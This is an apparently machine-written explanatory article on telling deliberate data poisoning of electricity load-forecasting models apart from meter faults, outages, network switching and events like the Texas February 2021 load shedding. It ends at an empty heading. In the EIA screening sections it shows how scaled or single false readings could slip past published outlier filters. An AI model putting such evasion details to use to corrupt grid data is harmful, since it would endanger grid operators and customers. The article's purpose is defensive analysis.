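# Telling deliberate poisoning from meter faults, outages and extreme weather in electricity data histories

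## What electricity data histories contain and what poisoning would add

Electricity companies forecast demand to decide in advance which power stations to run. Engineers call this demand "load" and usually measure it in megawatts (MW). The forecasting models learn from a data history, the stored record of past measurements of demand, weather and the state of grid equipment. Models for detecting electricity theft or classifying network disturbances learn from similar records.

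Electricity data histories always contain odd values, because meters break, radio links fail, storms cut customers off, and a cold evening occasionally pushes demand to a level the model was not trained on. An attacker could also deliberately alter the record so that a model trained on it behaves wrongly, which researchers call poisoning. The altered values might look much like the accidental ones.

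### From the meter to the training set

A customer's meter counts energy over short intervals, often 15 minutes or an hour. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) publishes rules for meter data that list what can go wrong at this step. The clock can drift, which puts a true evening peak in the wrong interval. A wrong scaling constant makes every reading too high or too low by the same factor. One phase of a three-phase supply can drop out of the measurement, and a technician can leave the meter in test mode, so that it records a test load instead of the customer's.

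Substation records also contain errors. Bouman, Schmeitz and colleagues (2024), in *Acquiring Better Load Estimates by Combining Anomaly and Change Point Detection*, analyzed 180 load records from Alliander, a Dutch distribution company. Some of its stations measure the size of the current but not its direction. When solar panels send power back up the line on a sunny afternoon, the readings from these stations look like ordinary consumption until someone corrects the sign.

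The reading then travels to a central system. A transmission error can turn it into a spike, or it may not arrive. In the Alliander records, a communication error typically appears as the same value repeated, and the researchers treated five identical readings as missing data.

In storage, good readings can be filed under the wrong customer because of a wrong meter number. Software also applies screening, which flags suspect values, and then imputation, which replaces missing or flagged values with estimates. The history then contains estimates as well as measurements. Under the California rules, gaps of up to two hours are filled along a straight line between the neighbouring readings, and longer gaps with the average of similar days. The rules also require the data manager to record, for each interval, which check a value failed and which method produced any estimate. These records document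 the value's provenance, meaning its origin and every change to it. A modeller who receives only the final values does not have this provenance.

Companies also add up readings for a feeder (a line from a substation to a group of customers), a town, or a balancing authority (the body that matches generation to demand in one area of the US grid). An accurate sum depends on an accurate map of which customers are connected to which line. When Alliander estimated a station's load from data about its customers, most of the failures occurred because the map included customers the station didn't serve or left out ones it did.

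Last comes the training set. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration under Sparse Load Forecasting* (2025) gives the usual form:

$$D_{tr} = \{(\mathbf{X}_{t-H}, \dots, \mathbf{X}_{t-1});\ L_t\}$$

Here $L_t$ is the load at time $t$, which the model has to predict, and each $\mathbf{X}$ holds the load, the weather and the time index of one earlier step, going back $H$ steps. A single wrong load value therefore enters the training set $H + 1$ times, once as the value to predict and then as an input to each of the next $H$ examples. With hourly data and a week of earlier values as input ($H = 168$), six consecutive bad hours affect 174 training examples.

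Bad data can also enter through the weather column. *Data Poisoning* (Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2024), a review of attacks on machine-learning models for the grid, describes forecasting software that gets its temperatures from an outside weather service. If an error in those temperatures reaches the archive, it corrupts the training set even when every meter reading is correct.

### Wrong values, and right values that are rare

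Natural corruption means wrong or missing values that nobody intended. Some come from meter faults. For example, a meter that loses one of three evenly loaded phases reads about a third too low. Others come from communication gaps. If the link to a substation fails overnight, the archive may repeat the last reading until morning.

Outages are harder to classify because the meter may be working correctly. When a tree brings down a line, the reading falls to zero, which is accurate for the electricity delivered but not for what customers wanted. Load shedding, in which the operator disconnects customers on purpose to keep the grid from collapsing, has the same effect on the record, as happened in Texas in February 2021. Both leave censored demand in the history, meaning demand that went unrecorded because customers had no supply. When power returns, consumption can jump above its normal level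 as heaters and refrigerators all start together. The California rules treat a spike after an outage as valid data. They also forbid using days with a power failure to estimate consumption on other days, since consumption on such days is not typical of the customer.

Network switching moves load between substations without changing the total. Suppose a cable fails and the operator closes a switch so that a neighbouring substation can supply the streets that lost power. The neighbour's reading rises and the original station's falls, even though customers' demand is the same as before. Bouman and colleagues found that such events can last from a few minutes to several months.

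An extreme event, finally, is a rare but real condition that the instruments measured correctly, such as record demand in a cold snap.

A modeller checking an odd value has to ask whether it matches the electricity that flowed, and whether that flow matched what customers wanted. A faulty meter's reading doesn't match the flow. A reading from a blackout matches the flow but not the demand. A reading from a cold snap matches both and is odd only in being rare, so any rule that flags rare values will flag it along with the errors.

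### What poisoning is and what it takes

Agah and colleagues write the attacker's problem as

$$\max_{\delta}\ L(\theta,\ x+\delta,\ y)$$

where $x$ is the model's input, $y$ its output, $\theta$ its internal parameters and $L$ the size of its error. The attacker looks for a small change $\delta$ that makes the error as large as possible without tripping the checks for bad data. In poisoning, $\delta$ goes into the training data. The parameters themselves then come out wrong, and they stay wrong until somebody retrains the model on clean data. If the attacker instead falsifies the inputs of a finished model at the moment of use, which the literature calls evasion, the model is sound and the trouble ends when the false inputs end.

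False data injection is a broader term from power engineering for feeding false measurements into a grid system. Agah and colleagues noticed that it overlaps with poisoning. The two overlap because live measurements are archived and later used to train models. A false measurement that misled a control room becomes poisoning once a training run includes it, even if the attacker only meant to mislead the control room.

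What would an attacker want? One possibility is a general loss of accuracy. Forecasters usually measure accuracy by the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), the average size of the error as a share of the true value:

$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100\%}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\frac{y_i-\hat{y}_i}{y_i}\right|$$

with $y_i$ the true load and $\hat{y}_i$ the forecast. Another is a bias in one direction. *A Self-scaled Approximate $\ell_0$ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) sets out the two cases: raised load values in the history lead to forecasts that are too high and waste money, and lowered ones lead to forecasts that are too low and raise the risk of brownouts. Agah and colleagues trace the same consequences, with generators running for nothing in the one case and load shedding in the other.

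The bias can be limited to a few hours of the year. If a model has a MAPE of 4% and an attack adds 20 percentage points of error in just 20 evening hours, the annual MAPE rises to about 4.05%, a change that nobody would notice. Yet those could be the hours when the operator has no spare generation. A backdoor is more selective still, because the model behaves normally until a particular pattern appears in its inputs. Work on this is recent, and *Mind the Intention* (2026) studies backdoors in models whose forecasts steer local distribution networks.

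According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), a poisoning attacker needs to control a subset of the training data, by inserting or modifying samples. A backdoor generally requires control over later inputs too, because the attacker has to supply the pattern that triggers it. NIST also grades attackers by knowledge, from "white-box" (full knowledge of the data and the model) to "black-box" (little or none). On the grid, an attacker could enter at any stage between the meter and the training set, and the stage affects how much data they can change. A customer who tampers with one meter changes one small record, while an intruder in the central archive could change thousands. An attacker can scale a block of readings up or down without knowing anything about the model, but needs to know a good deal to place a bias in 20 chosen hours and keep it under the thresholds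 of the screening rules.

### A feeder that drops 40% for six hours

A feeder that normally carries 10 MW might read 6 MW from noon until six in the evening, then return to 10 MW. The record would be 24 megawatt-hours below normal, spread over 24 quarter-hour values.

| Cause | What else the modeller would expect to find | What to do with the six hours |
|---|---|---|
| Meter fault | Customers' own meters still add up to about 10 MW | Delete and reconstruct from those meters or similar days |
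| Communication gap | Repeated values, or part of the customer readings missing from a sum | Reread the meters if they kept the data; otherwise reconstruct |
| Outage on part of the feeder | An entry in the outage log, perhaps a spike afterwards | Keep as a record of supply; reconstruct demand before training |
| Load shedding | An emergency order, similar drops on other feeders | The same, with wider error margins, since few comparable days exist |
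| Network switching | A neighbouring feeder about 4 MW higher | Keep for regional totals; correct for a model of this feeder |
| Real change in demand | A factory shutdown, or strong sun on rooftop panels | Keep |
| Poisoning | A second copy of the readings that disagrees, or an unexplained edit in the archive | Set aside, preserve the evidence, investigate, restore from the untouched copy |

The shape of the drop is weak evidence of its cause. In the Alliander records, events of up to six hours were generally measurement errors, while those between six hours and three days included both longer measurement errors and short switching events. This drop falls exactly on the six-hour boundary, and Bouman and colleagues say the categories are not fixed.

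Standard billing checks would not help much either. One California check compares a customer's average daily use over the month with the same month a year earlier, and raises an alarm if the difference is more than 50%. On this feeder, the difference would be about 0.3%. The check's listed causes are dropped phases, wrong constants, fast or slow meters, and "energy diversion", which is theft. Accidental and deliberate causes trigger the same alarm, so somebody has to look at the customer's history, telephone, or visit the site to find out which it was.

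A different California check helps locate the problem by comparing the sum of the interval readings with the meter's running total over the same period. If the interval values changed after they left the meter, the two figures disagree. If the meter under-read because of a lost phase, both figures fall together and the check passes. The check cannot distinguish a faulty data link from an intruder, because both change the values after they leave the meter.

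### The two opposite mistakes

A modeller who cannot determine what caused an unusual reading may keep poisoned data or delete true data, and the two mistakes can do similar damage. If an attacker lowers the recorded peaks on cold evenings, the model learns to forecast too little demand then. If a cautious analyst deletes those peaks because they look implausible, the model may learn the same thing without any attack.

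Stricter screening makes the first mistake less common and the second more common. Because honest readings are so numerous, even a low error rate produces many false alarms. A rule that wrongly flagged one honest value in a thousand would flag about 35 a year at a station with quarter-hour readings, and roughly 6,300 a year across the 180 Alliander records. Few companies could investigate each one, so most would be deleted or replaced by default.

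Some approaches fall between accepting a reading and rejecting it. Alliander's experts could label a reading "uncertain" when they couldn't decide whether it was normal. Robust fitting limits the influence of points far from the general pattern when estimating a model, so nobody has to judge each value separately. However, it reduces the influence of a real cold snap as well as a forgery, because both can lie far from that pattern.

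### Has anyone done it?

The reviews and incident reports discussed here contain no publicly confirmed case of someone poisoning a grid model's training data, but they are far from a complete record of incidents. The concern is not new. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Assess the Impact and Evaluate the Response to Cybersecurity Issues (AIERCI)* (2018) describes a $3.04 million project, begun in 2016, to detect attacks on the data behind load and renewable-energy forecasts.

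Some research papers do point to a real event. *Forecasting*, a survey of the whole field by Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), cites a 2018 cyberattack on the US power grid as a major incident related to false data in forecasting. It does not identify the attack or describe any altered data. The 2025 paper on outlier detection mentions a 2018 attack on "a major U.S. load forecasting service provider", again without a source.

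The incident they have in mind may be the spring 2018 intrusion at Energy Services Group, which supplies software to utilities and gas pipelines, but that is a guess. Utility Dive reported that some Duke Energy customers in Ohio might get late bills and that a pricing platform was unavailable. SecurityWeek reported that the attack hit a system for exchanging documents such as purchase orders and invoices. E&E News, in *Attack on natural gas network shows rising cyberthreat*, reported that Duke cut some connections to avoid corrupted files and that gas and electricity kept flowing. None of the three outlets reported a changed load history. A second candidate from 2018 fits no better. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of U.S. electric utility control rooms* (2018) records intruders who reached utility networks through trusted vendors. A poisoner would need that kind of access, but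 the entry does not mention training data.

An attack can also leave traces that resemble a fault. In March 2019, attackers repeatedly cut the renewable-energy company sPower off from a dozen generation sites, five minutes at a time, over 12 hours (Bonderud, 2019). In a data history, any measurements lost during those interruptions would look like the result of a faulty communication link.

The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that poisoning has never happened. Customers notice late bills and operators notice a blank screen, but a forecast that runs slightly low on a few evenings has many innocent explanations. To confirm poisoning, a company would have to suspect its own archive, have an untouched copy to compare it with, and then decide to publish. Without a public example of a real attack, researchers have to invent the attacks they use to test their defences. And because no cases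 are confirmed, while faults, gaps and switching events fill the records of a single Dutch company, a modeller who finds an odd value should check the ordinary explanations first. Concluding that the data was poisoned requires more specific evidence than an odd shape, such as two copies of the same reading that disagree and an edit that nobody can account for.

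## The US hourly demand record and the rules that screen it

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) has collected hourly demand figures from balancing authorities across the 48 contiguous states since July 2015. Planners and researchers use the figures in models of the grid. Researchers have screened the record and published their rules, with the number of hours each rule flagged, so it is a good place to examine how much a modeller can learn from a screening rule about the origin of an odd value.

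### Demand as a difference between two totals

No meter measures the demand of a whole balancing authority. The authority meters the output of its power stations and the flow on the tie lines to its neighbours, and then subtracts:

$$D = NG - TI$$

Here $D$ is demand, $NG$ is net generation (output after the stations' own consumption) and $TI$ is total interchange, which is positive when power flows out.

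Suppose an authority generates 8,000 MW and imports 2,000 MW. Its interchange is −2,000 MW, so its demand is 10,000 MW. Data errors can change the calculated demand even when customers use the same amount of electricity. If the interchange figure is missing and software enters a zero, calculated demand is 8,000 MW. If somebody enters the imports with the wrong sign, it is 6,000 MW. If the reported generation total drops to zero, it is 2,000 MW.

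The subtraction also magnifies small errors for an authority that exports most of its power. If it generates 10,000 MW and exports 6,000 MW, demand is 4,000 MW. Overstating generation by 5% then adds 500 MW, or 12.5%, to the demand figure.

EIA's guide to the record's known problems (EIA 2016) lists errors of this kind by authority. On 30 November 2015, PacifiCorp East reported negative demand for two hours and unusually large demand for three. Its net generation was also negative or unusually large, so the error probably began in the generation figure and carried over into demand. Duke Energy Carolinas reported zero generation for one hour every day from 3 to 23 November 2015, just after the clocks went back. EIA found that many authorities had trouble with clock changes, which may explain this pattern even though its regularity could look deliberate.

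One odd entry in the guide was correct. Gridforce, an authority that consists only of power plants, reported negative generation on most days in April and May 2016 because its plants were off-line and drawing power from the grid for their own equipment.

### Filing, revising and disagreeing

Authorities file each hour's demand within 60 minutes of the end of the hour. They file it again by 7 a.m. Eastern time the next day, together with generation and interchange. EIA publishes each authority's figures "as is", including strange values.

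Some screening happens before the figures reach EIA, however. Under EIA's reporting instructions (EIA 2022), authorities should leave an hour blank if the value is anomalous and fill in a valid figure as soon as possible. They should also submit corrections within 30 days when an unexpected error exceeds 10 megawatt-hours (MWh) in any hour. Old values therefore change for legitimate reasons, and a difference between last month's download and today's is probably a routine correction.

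Disagreement between two copies of a reading is also weaker evidence in this record than it would be on a single feeder. Two neighbouring authorities each report the flow on the lines between them, and the figures should match. In 2016, PJM, which runs the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic region, reported figures that didn't match those of any of its eight neighbours. Figures from the Midwestern operator MISO differed from those of ten of its eleven neighbours. Both operators were sending EIA figures other than the ones that neighbouring authorities agree on by the end of the next business day.

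The data are still known to contain such mismatches. Catalyst Cooperative's *EIA Form 930*, a guide for users of the Public Utility Data Liberation (PUDL) project, which republishes US energy data, gives the example of an authority that reports receiving 100 MWh from a neighbour that reports sending only 50. It also warns that subtracting interchange from generation sometimes gives a very different number from the demand the authority reported. Modellers cannot check the hourly figures against EIA's monthly generation statistics either. EIA (2025) explained that the hourly figures cover only some of the country's generating units, so the two totals never match.

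Two authorities' interchange figures can disagree because an attacker altered one of them or because the authorities used different databases. Telling these cases apart requires knowing which source each authority used for that hour.

### Eight filters

The most thorough published screening of this record is by Ruggles, Farnham and colleagues (2020), in *Developing reliable hourly electricity demand data through screening and imputation*. They downloaded the data in September 2019 and kept the four years from July 2015 to July 2019. They dropped two of the 56 authorities that reported demand because their data were unusable. Ohio Valley Electric Corporation had no value for 34% of its hours, and 13% of Seminole Electric Cooperative's values were negative or zero.

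The remaining 54 authorities should have supplied 1,893,456 hourly values. Of these, 41,015 (2.2%) were missing, and the filters flagged another 9,016 (about 0.5%). Missing hours were concentrated in small and mid-sized authorities, and eleven authorities each lacked more than 1,000 hours.

The team's blog post *Usable electricity usage data for the United States* describes how they designed the filters. They plotted the data, picked out the values that were obviously wrong, identified what made them stand out, and wrote a rule for each type of error. They then tuned the thresholds to keep as much good data as possible. The filters are therefore based on errors that a person can see on a chart, not on forged values made to look ordinary.

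The filters run in a fixed order:

| Filter | What it flags | Hours flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negative or zero | Any value of zero or below | 863 |
| 2. Identical run | The third and later values in a run of identical ones | 3,861 |
| 3. Global demand | Values at least 10 times the authority's four-year median | 170 |
| 4. Global demand ± 1 hour | The hours on either side of those extreme values | 285 |
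| 5. Local demand | Values far from an estimate built from the surrounding days | 671 |
| 6. Double-sided delta | A single hour that jumps away from the hours before and after it | 1,212 |
| 7. Single-sided delta | A run of hours that breaks away from the curve and from expectations | 181 |
| 8. Anomalous region | Values that are still unflagged in the middle of a chaotic stretch | 1,773 |

The first four filters remove gross errors before they can distort the later calculations. The next three compare each value with its surroundings. They measure the normal spread by the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the values, because a few extreme readings barely affect it. Each authority's thresholds come from its own data, so the same rules can work for both PJM, with a median demand of 88,679 MW, and New Smyrna Beach in Florida, with 45 MW.

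The local demand filter comes closest to asking whether a value is plausible. In PUDL's version of the code, which Catalyst Cooperative's *pudl.analysis.timeseries_cleaning* documents, the expected demand is

$$\hat d_t = m_t + s_t\,\frac{m_t}{M_t}$$

where $m_t$ is the median over 48 hours, $M_t$ is the median over 20 days, and $s_t$ is the usual gap between demand at that time of day and the 48-hour median. The filter flags a value that lies more than 3.5 interquartile ranges above $\hat d_t$ or more than 2.5 below it.

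Suppose an authority has both medians at 10,000 MW, evening demand that usually runs 1,500 MW higher, and an interquartile range of 1,800 MW. The expected evening value is then 11,500 MW, and the filter flags anything above 17,800 MW or below 7,000 MW. An attacker could cut the recorded evening demand by 30%, to 8,050 MW, and stay within those limits, although a sudden cut might still trigger one of the delta filters.

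### Filling the gaps from neighbouring areas

Ruggles and colleagues then had 50,031 hours to fill, counting both the missing and the flagged ones. They estimated each from a regression on the logarithm of demand:

$$d'_{r,t} = \alpha_1 d'_{r,t-1} + \alpha_2 d'_{r,t+1} + \boldsymbol{\beta}\cdot\mathbf{d}'_{-r,t} + \gamma\,C_{r,t} + \varepsilon$$

The estimate for authority $r$ at hour $t$ uses the authority's own demand an hour earlier and an hour later, the demand of the other 53 authorities in the same hour ($\mathbf{d}'_{-r,t}$), and $C_{r,t}$, the authority's average for that time of day and time of year. $C_{r,t}$ matters most in long gaps. Early tests without it gave poor results because authorities with quite different daily patterns skewed the estimates.

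Many of these inputs are themselves missing, so the method, called multiple imputation by chained equations, starts by filling every gap with a random draw from the observed data. It then fits the regression for one authority, replaces that authority's filled-in values with the new estimates, and moves on to the next. The researchers ran ten rounds of this, repeated the procedure 16 times from different random starts, and averaged the results.

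To test the estimates, they deleted good values in gaps of the same lengths as the real ones and compared the estimates with the deleted values. The mean absolute percentage error averaged 3.5% across authorities and ranged from 1.3% to 11%. The estimates were 0.33% too low on average and 4.0% too low at the Imperial Irrigation District in southern California.

All the values in this test had already passed the filters, so 3.5% is the error for ordinary hours. The test did not measure the error for a record peak that the filters had removed. For such a peak, the seasonal average pulls the estimate towards a normal day, and demand data from the other authorities corrects for this only if they had the same weather. A wrong value that passes the filters can also cause errors elsewhere, because the regressions use it to estimate demand there.

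### EIA's more cautious rule

EIA itself flags far fewer values. According to Ruggles and colleagues, it treats an hourly value as anomalous if it is missing, negative, zero, or at least 1.5 times the highest demand the authority had previously reported. EIA replaces these values only in regional and national totals and leaves the authority's own series unchanged. It uses the authority's day-ahead forecast if a trustworthy one exists, otherwise the previous hour's value, and failing that, the value from the same hour of the previous day. If all three are unusable, the authority in effect counts as zero in the total, which can happen when a gap lasts several days.

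The reason for the caution is that companies build enough power stations to cover the few hours of highest demand in a year, so those hours largely determine the size and cost of the system. Deleting real peaks as errors would lead planners to build too little, and keeping false ones would lead them to build too much. The blog post reports that keeping the four highest hours in one region's raw data would make a planning model build 60,000 MW of capacity instead of about 40,000 MW.

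The choice between the two approaches made little difference for planning. Ruggles and colleagues ran a model of the cheapest power system on national and regional totals, once with EIA's cleaned data and once with their own. Most of the capacities differed by less than 5% between the two runs, and only one differed by more than 10%. A forecasting model that learns from every hour of a single authority's record would be more sensitive to errors that don't affect the peak.

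EIA still removes outliers, but it may have changed the 1.5 threshold since the 2020 account that reported it. Catalyst Cooperative's *out_eia930__hourly_operations* table, which runs into 2026, has a column of demand figures in which EIA has removed outliers and filled in missing values, but the table's description gives no threshold.

### What the 1.5 rule catches and what it passes

For an authority whose highest past demand is 10,000 MW, the rule flags a blank, a zero, a reading of −300 MW and anything from 15,000 MW up. It catches a misplaced decimal point that turns 6,000 MW into 60,000 MW.

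The rule passes a reading of 14,900 MW, almost 50% above the most the authority has supplied. It also passes an error that doubles a night-time demand of 4,000 MW to 8,000 MW, because 8,000 MW is normal for an afternoon. It sets no lower limit above zero, so it would accept the low readings that load shedding left in the Texas record in February 2021.

Suppose a metering fault makes the authority's demand read 10% high from January to June. True demand between 5,000 and 9,500 MW is recorded as 5,500 to 10,450 MW. The rule never flags these readings, because true demand would have to reach about 13,640 MW before the recorded value hit the 15,000 MW limit. The false reading of 10,450 MW also becomes the new past maximum, which raises the limit to 15,675 MW. An attacker could exploit this with a single false reading of 14,900 MW, which would pass and, if EIA counted it as the new maximum, raise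 the limit to 22,350 MW.

The eight filters would miss the six-month error too, for a reason that follows from how they set their thresholds. When every reading is 10% too high, the medians and the interquartile range also rise by 10%. The upper test of the local demand filter, with $q$ as the interquartile range, becomes

$$1.1\,d_t > 1.1\,\hat d_t + 3.5 \times 1.1\,q$$

and the 1.1 cancels. The delta filters scale in the same way. The start and end of the fault leave a step in the record that might trip the single-sided filter, but a drift that built up over several weeks wouldn't leave even that. If the fault is in the generation total, the reported figures still balance, because the authority calculated demand from the faulty total.

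The rules would also miss the change if a poisoner multiplied six months of demand by 1.1. A rule against sustained shifts could catch this, but it would also flag real changes. For example, in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, EIA reported that demand on the California system had decreased substantially. That decrease was real, and a model of the following months needed to learn it.

### True values that looked wrong

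The filters also flagged some hours in which the recorded demand was correct. Ruggles and colleagues found them by running the filters again on the cleaned data, which flagged 720 hours.

Of these, 608 were identical runs, mostly at authorities with an average demand below 300 MW. Authorities report in whole megawatts, and at New Smyrna Beach, where median demand is 45 MW, one megawatt is more than 2% of demand. Three equal readings in a row are therefore quite likely there in the quiet hours of the night, but would be extremely unlikely at PJM. The same rule applies to both, so some of the 3,861 hours it flagged on the first pass were probably genuine readings from small authorities. The researchers point to a few at New Smyrna Beach but don't give a total.

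In another 11 hourly records, the imputed value was almost the same as the original. The local demand filter had flagged all 11 because demand shifted with a quick change in the weather and the 48-hour median had not yet adjusted. The researchers weren't concerned about so few cases, and the replacements barely changed the data.

Eleven is a minimum, though, because the check finds a false flag only when the imputed value happens to agree with the original. If a storm pushed one authority's demand far above what its neighbours and the season suggested, the imputed value would be lower than the true one, and the hour would look like a corrected error. EIA's rule exists to protect such peaks. Counting the real peaks that were wrongly flagged would require comparing the 9,016 flagged hours with weather records and operators' logs, which was not part of the study.

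### A flag names the rule that fired

Each flagged hour is labeled with the name of the filter that flagged it. A run of identical values might come from a frozen data link, a small town on a quiet night, or an intruder who kept replaying an old reading, and all three get the label "identical run". A single faulty data link could also produce zeros one day, a frozen value the next and a spike when it reconnects, and the record would show three labels for one cause.

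The labels also depend on the order of the filters, because later filters skip any hour that an earlier one has flagged. Three zeros in a row are therefore labelled "negative or zero" and never as an identical run, even if a frozen reading caused them.

Current practice keeps more of the evidence. PUDL applies the screening rules from 2020 to EIA data that now runs into 2026 and to a similar federal collection that goes back to 2006. It has made small changes to the rules, such as a global limit of 9 medians instead of 10. Its tables show reported demand beside imputed demand, so a user can undo any replacement. Catalyst Cooperative's *core_pudl__codes_imputation_reasons* also requires every imputed value to have a code for the reason it was flagged.

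The codes include `MISSING_VALUE`, `IDENTICAL_RUN`, `LOCAL_OUTLIER_HIGH`, `LOCAL_OUTLIER_LOW`, `DOUBLE_DELTA` and `BAD_YEAR`, which marks a year with too little data to repair. Each code describes a numerical test, although PUDL calls the codes "reasons". None can identify a meter fault, an outage or suspected tampering, because the software has only the demand figures. For example, `LOCAL_OUTLIER_HIGH` would be the right code for a double-counted power station, a forged peak or the coldest evening in ten years.

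PUDL fills the gaps differently from Ruggles and colleagues. Catalyst Cooperative's *Timeseries Imputation* explains that it uses a method Xinyu Chen developed for forecasting many related series at once. The software arranges a year of readings in a block with three axes, for authority, day and hour of the day. It then fills the blanks by assuming that a few shared patterns can account for most of the block. It processes each year separately, so a value from 2024 doesn't affect an estimate for 2025.

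Catalyst Cooperative tested this on 30 months of data without flags. It deleted hours in the pattern of 30 badly damaged months, then compared the estimates with the deleted values. The average error for balancing authorities was 2–3%, lower than the 3.5% from 2020, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the two tests used different hours and gap patterns. The newer test has the same weakness as the earlier one, because a month without flags is unlikely to contain the extremes that the filters tend to remove.

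A modeller who has both the reported value and the code can look up the weather for a flagged evening and restore the reading if it was real. This works only for values that EIA received. If an authority's staff mistake a true peak for an error and leave the hour blank, as the instructions require for anomalous values, PUDL will record it as `MISSING_VALUE`, and there will be no original to restore unless the authority later files one.

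## The Texas outages of February 2021, recorded as low demand

Early on 15 February 2021, the operator of the main Texas grid began disconnecting customers because power stations were failing in the cold. The disconnections continued for almost three days. The load history for those days shows unusually low demand, although Texans wanted more electricity than in any previous winter.

### Three days of load shedding

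The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) balances about 90% of the state's load. It can import at most 1,220 MW from neighbouring grids, so power stations in its own area have to meet nearly all demand. The fullest official account of the storm, often called Winter Storm Uri, is *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), by FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid.

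On the evening of 14 February, ERCOT's load reached 69,871 MW, a winter record. *Assessing the Potential for Building Sector Retrofits to Mitigate ERCOT Electricity Shortfalls* (2024), which modelled the state's buildings, attributes up to 72% of demand during the storm to heating homes and businesses. Overnight, generators froze or ran short of gas. From the morning of 15 February to the early afternoon of 17 February, an average of 34,000 MW of generation was unavailable, nearly half the record load.

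ERCOT first ordered utilities to cut 1,000 MW at 1:20 a.m. on 15 February. More generators failed, and within 40 minutes it had raised the total to 10,500 MW. FERC and NERC give these readings:

| Time | Total cuts ordered (MW) | Generation (MW) | Recorded load (MW) | Frequency (Hz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:45 a.m. | 2,000 | 61,494 | 62,690 | 59.820 |
| 1:50 a.m. | 5,000 | 61,273 | 61,469 | 59.496 |
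| 1:55 a.m. | 8,500 | 60,374 | 61,583 | 59.306 |
| 2:02 a.m. | 10,500 | 57,002 | 58,197 | above 60.0 |
| 2:09 a.m. | 10,500 | 53,578 | 54,775 | 60.094 |

The frequency of the alternating current is normally 60 hertz (Hz), and it falls when consumption exceeds generation. It stayed below 59.4 Hz for four minutes and 23 seconds. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, another 17,000 MW of generation would have disconnected automatically, which could have blacked out the whole grid.

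The cuts reached 20,000 MW by 7 p.m. that day. ERCOT ordered the last of the load restored just before midnight on 17 February. Magness (2021), then ERCOT's president, reported in *Review of February 2021 Extreme Cold Weather Event* that the cuts lasted 70.5 hours, compared with 7.5 hours in the cold spell of 2011. The review also gives ERCOT's estimate that load would have peaked at 76,819 MW without the cuts. More than 4.5 million people lost power during the storm and at least 210 died.

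### Accurate readings that understate demand

In answers to questions from the U.S. House of Representatives (2021), ERCOT explained that it had curtailed customers' demand to match a rapidly shrinking supply. During the cuts, the load readings therefore measured how much electricity the grid could deliver. In simplified form:

$$L_t = \min(D_t,\ S_t)$$

Here $L_t$ is the recorded load, $D_t$ is customer demand and $S_t$ is the supply the operator can safely use. On an ordinary day $S_t$ exceeds $D_t$, so the recorded load equals demand. During load shedding the recorded load equals $S_t$, so demand is censored and a modeller can infer only that it was at least $S_t$.

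Readers who don't know about the censoring can draw the wrong conclusion from accurate figures. Daily Energy Insider's *Power plants in Texas are able to handle recent winter cold snap* compared a later peak of 68,862 megawatt-hours (MWh) in one hour with a peak "actual demand" of 69,215 MWh in the 2021 storm. Those two peaks are almost equal, but ERCOT's estimate of 76,819 MW for 2021 demand is about 12% higher than the later peak.

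Even the uncensored peak on 14 February has more than one value. FERC and NERC give 69,871 MW, while Magness gave 69,222 MW ten days after the event in slides marked as preliminary. The 649 MW difference probably comes from revision or different ways of measuring the peak. A modeller who found this difference between two copies of a load history would have little reason to suspect an attacker.

Censoring can also make a good forecast look bad. ERCOT's forecast on 14 February for the next day's peak was only 0.05% below its later estimate of demand without the cuts. If the peak fell in the hour when ERCOT was cutting 20,000 MW, the recorded load would have been about 56,800 MW, and the forecast would have looked 35% too high. An automatic test for choosing between models would then favour one that had predicted too little demand.

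### Four cold evenings

A small invented example shows what training on these hours does. Suppose demand rises by 700 MW for every degree Fahrenheit that the temperature drops, and the operator cuts 20,000 MW on the coldest evening:

| Temperature | Demand (MW) | Recorded load (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 40°F | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 30°F | 57,000 | 57,000 |
| 20°F | 64,000 | 64,000 |
| 10°F | 71,000 | 51,000 |

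In a straight-line model fitted to the recorded values by least squares, demand rises by only 100 MW for each degree the temperature falls. The model forecasts 57,000 MW for another evening at 10°F, which is 14,000 MW too low, and 54,000 MW for a mild evening at 40°F, which is 4,000 MW too high.

A more flexible model can wrongly learn that extreme cold lowers demand. For example, a model that looks up the past evening with the closest temperature predicts 64,000 MW at 20°F but 51,000 MW at 10°F. A real history has thousands of ordinary hours, so three bad days would shift a fitted straight line much less than they do in this example. They could still mislead a flexible model, because few other hours are that cold.

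### Keep, delete or reconstruct

The modeller can keep the censored value, delete it, or replace it with an estimate of demand. On the four evenings, the results for 10°F are:

| Treatment | Straight-line forecast (MW) | Closest-evening forecast (MW) | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 57,000 | 51,000 | None |
| Delete | 71,000 | 64,000 | When the cuts began and ended |
| Reconstruct | 71,000 | 71,000 | How much demand went unserved in each hour |

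Keeping the value makes sense for a model that forecasts how much electricity the grid will deliver, outages included, but it's the worst of the three options for a model that forecasts how much customers want to use.

Deletion works well for the straight line only because the example assumes demand keeps rising at the same rate. In the southern states it can rise faster, as backup electric heaters switch on. FERC and NERC found that even ERCOT's forecast for a severe winter, which peak load should exceed only one time in ten, was 14.3% too low. This was partly because the forecast was based on many mild winters and few cold ones. They suggested developing extreme-winter forecasts from a sample of cold winters. Deleting February 2021 would remove some of that sample's most useful hours.

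It also damages more than three days of training data. If the model takes the previous week's load as input, the examples for the following 168 hours also have gaps, and the modeller has to discard them or fill the gaps with estimates.

The dates of the cuts can also be uncertain. Secure the Grid's *TRE Region OE 417 Data for February 2021* (2021), a copy of the disturbance reports that utilities file with the federal government, lists load shedding as starting at 1:23 a.m. on 15 February, close to the time of ERCOT's first order. But the entry ends at 5:30 a.m. on 19 February, more than a day after ERCOT told utilities to restore the remaining load. Some customers were still waiting for repairs after ice damage, which may explain the later date. A modeller who deleted the whole period would lose an extra 29 hours of cold-weather readings, most of them nearly complete.

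A modeller who knows only the dates can treat each reading as a lower limit on demand, which is better than deleting it. Censored regression, a standard statistical method, penalizes the model for predicting demand below the limit but not above it. In the example, this would rule out a forecast of 45,000 MW at 10°F but would not show which of 64,000 and 71,000 MW is more accurate.

### How much demand was missing

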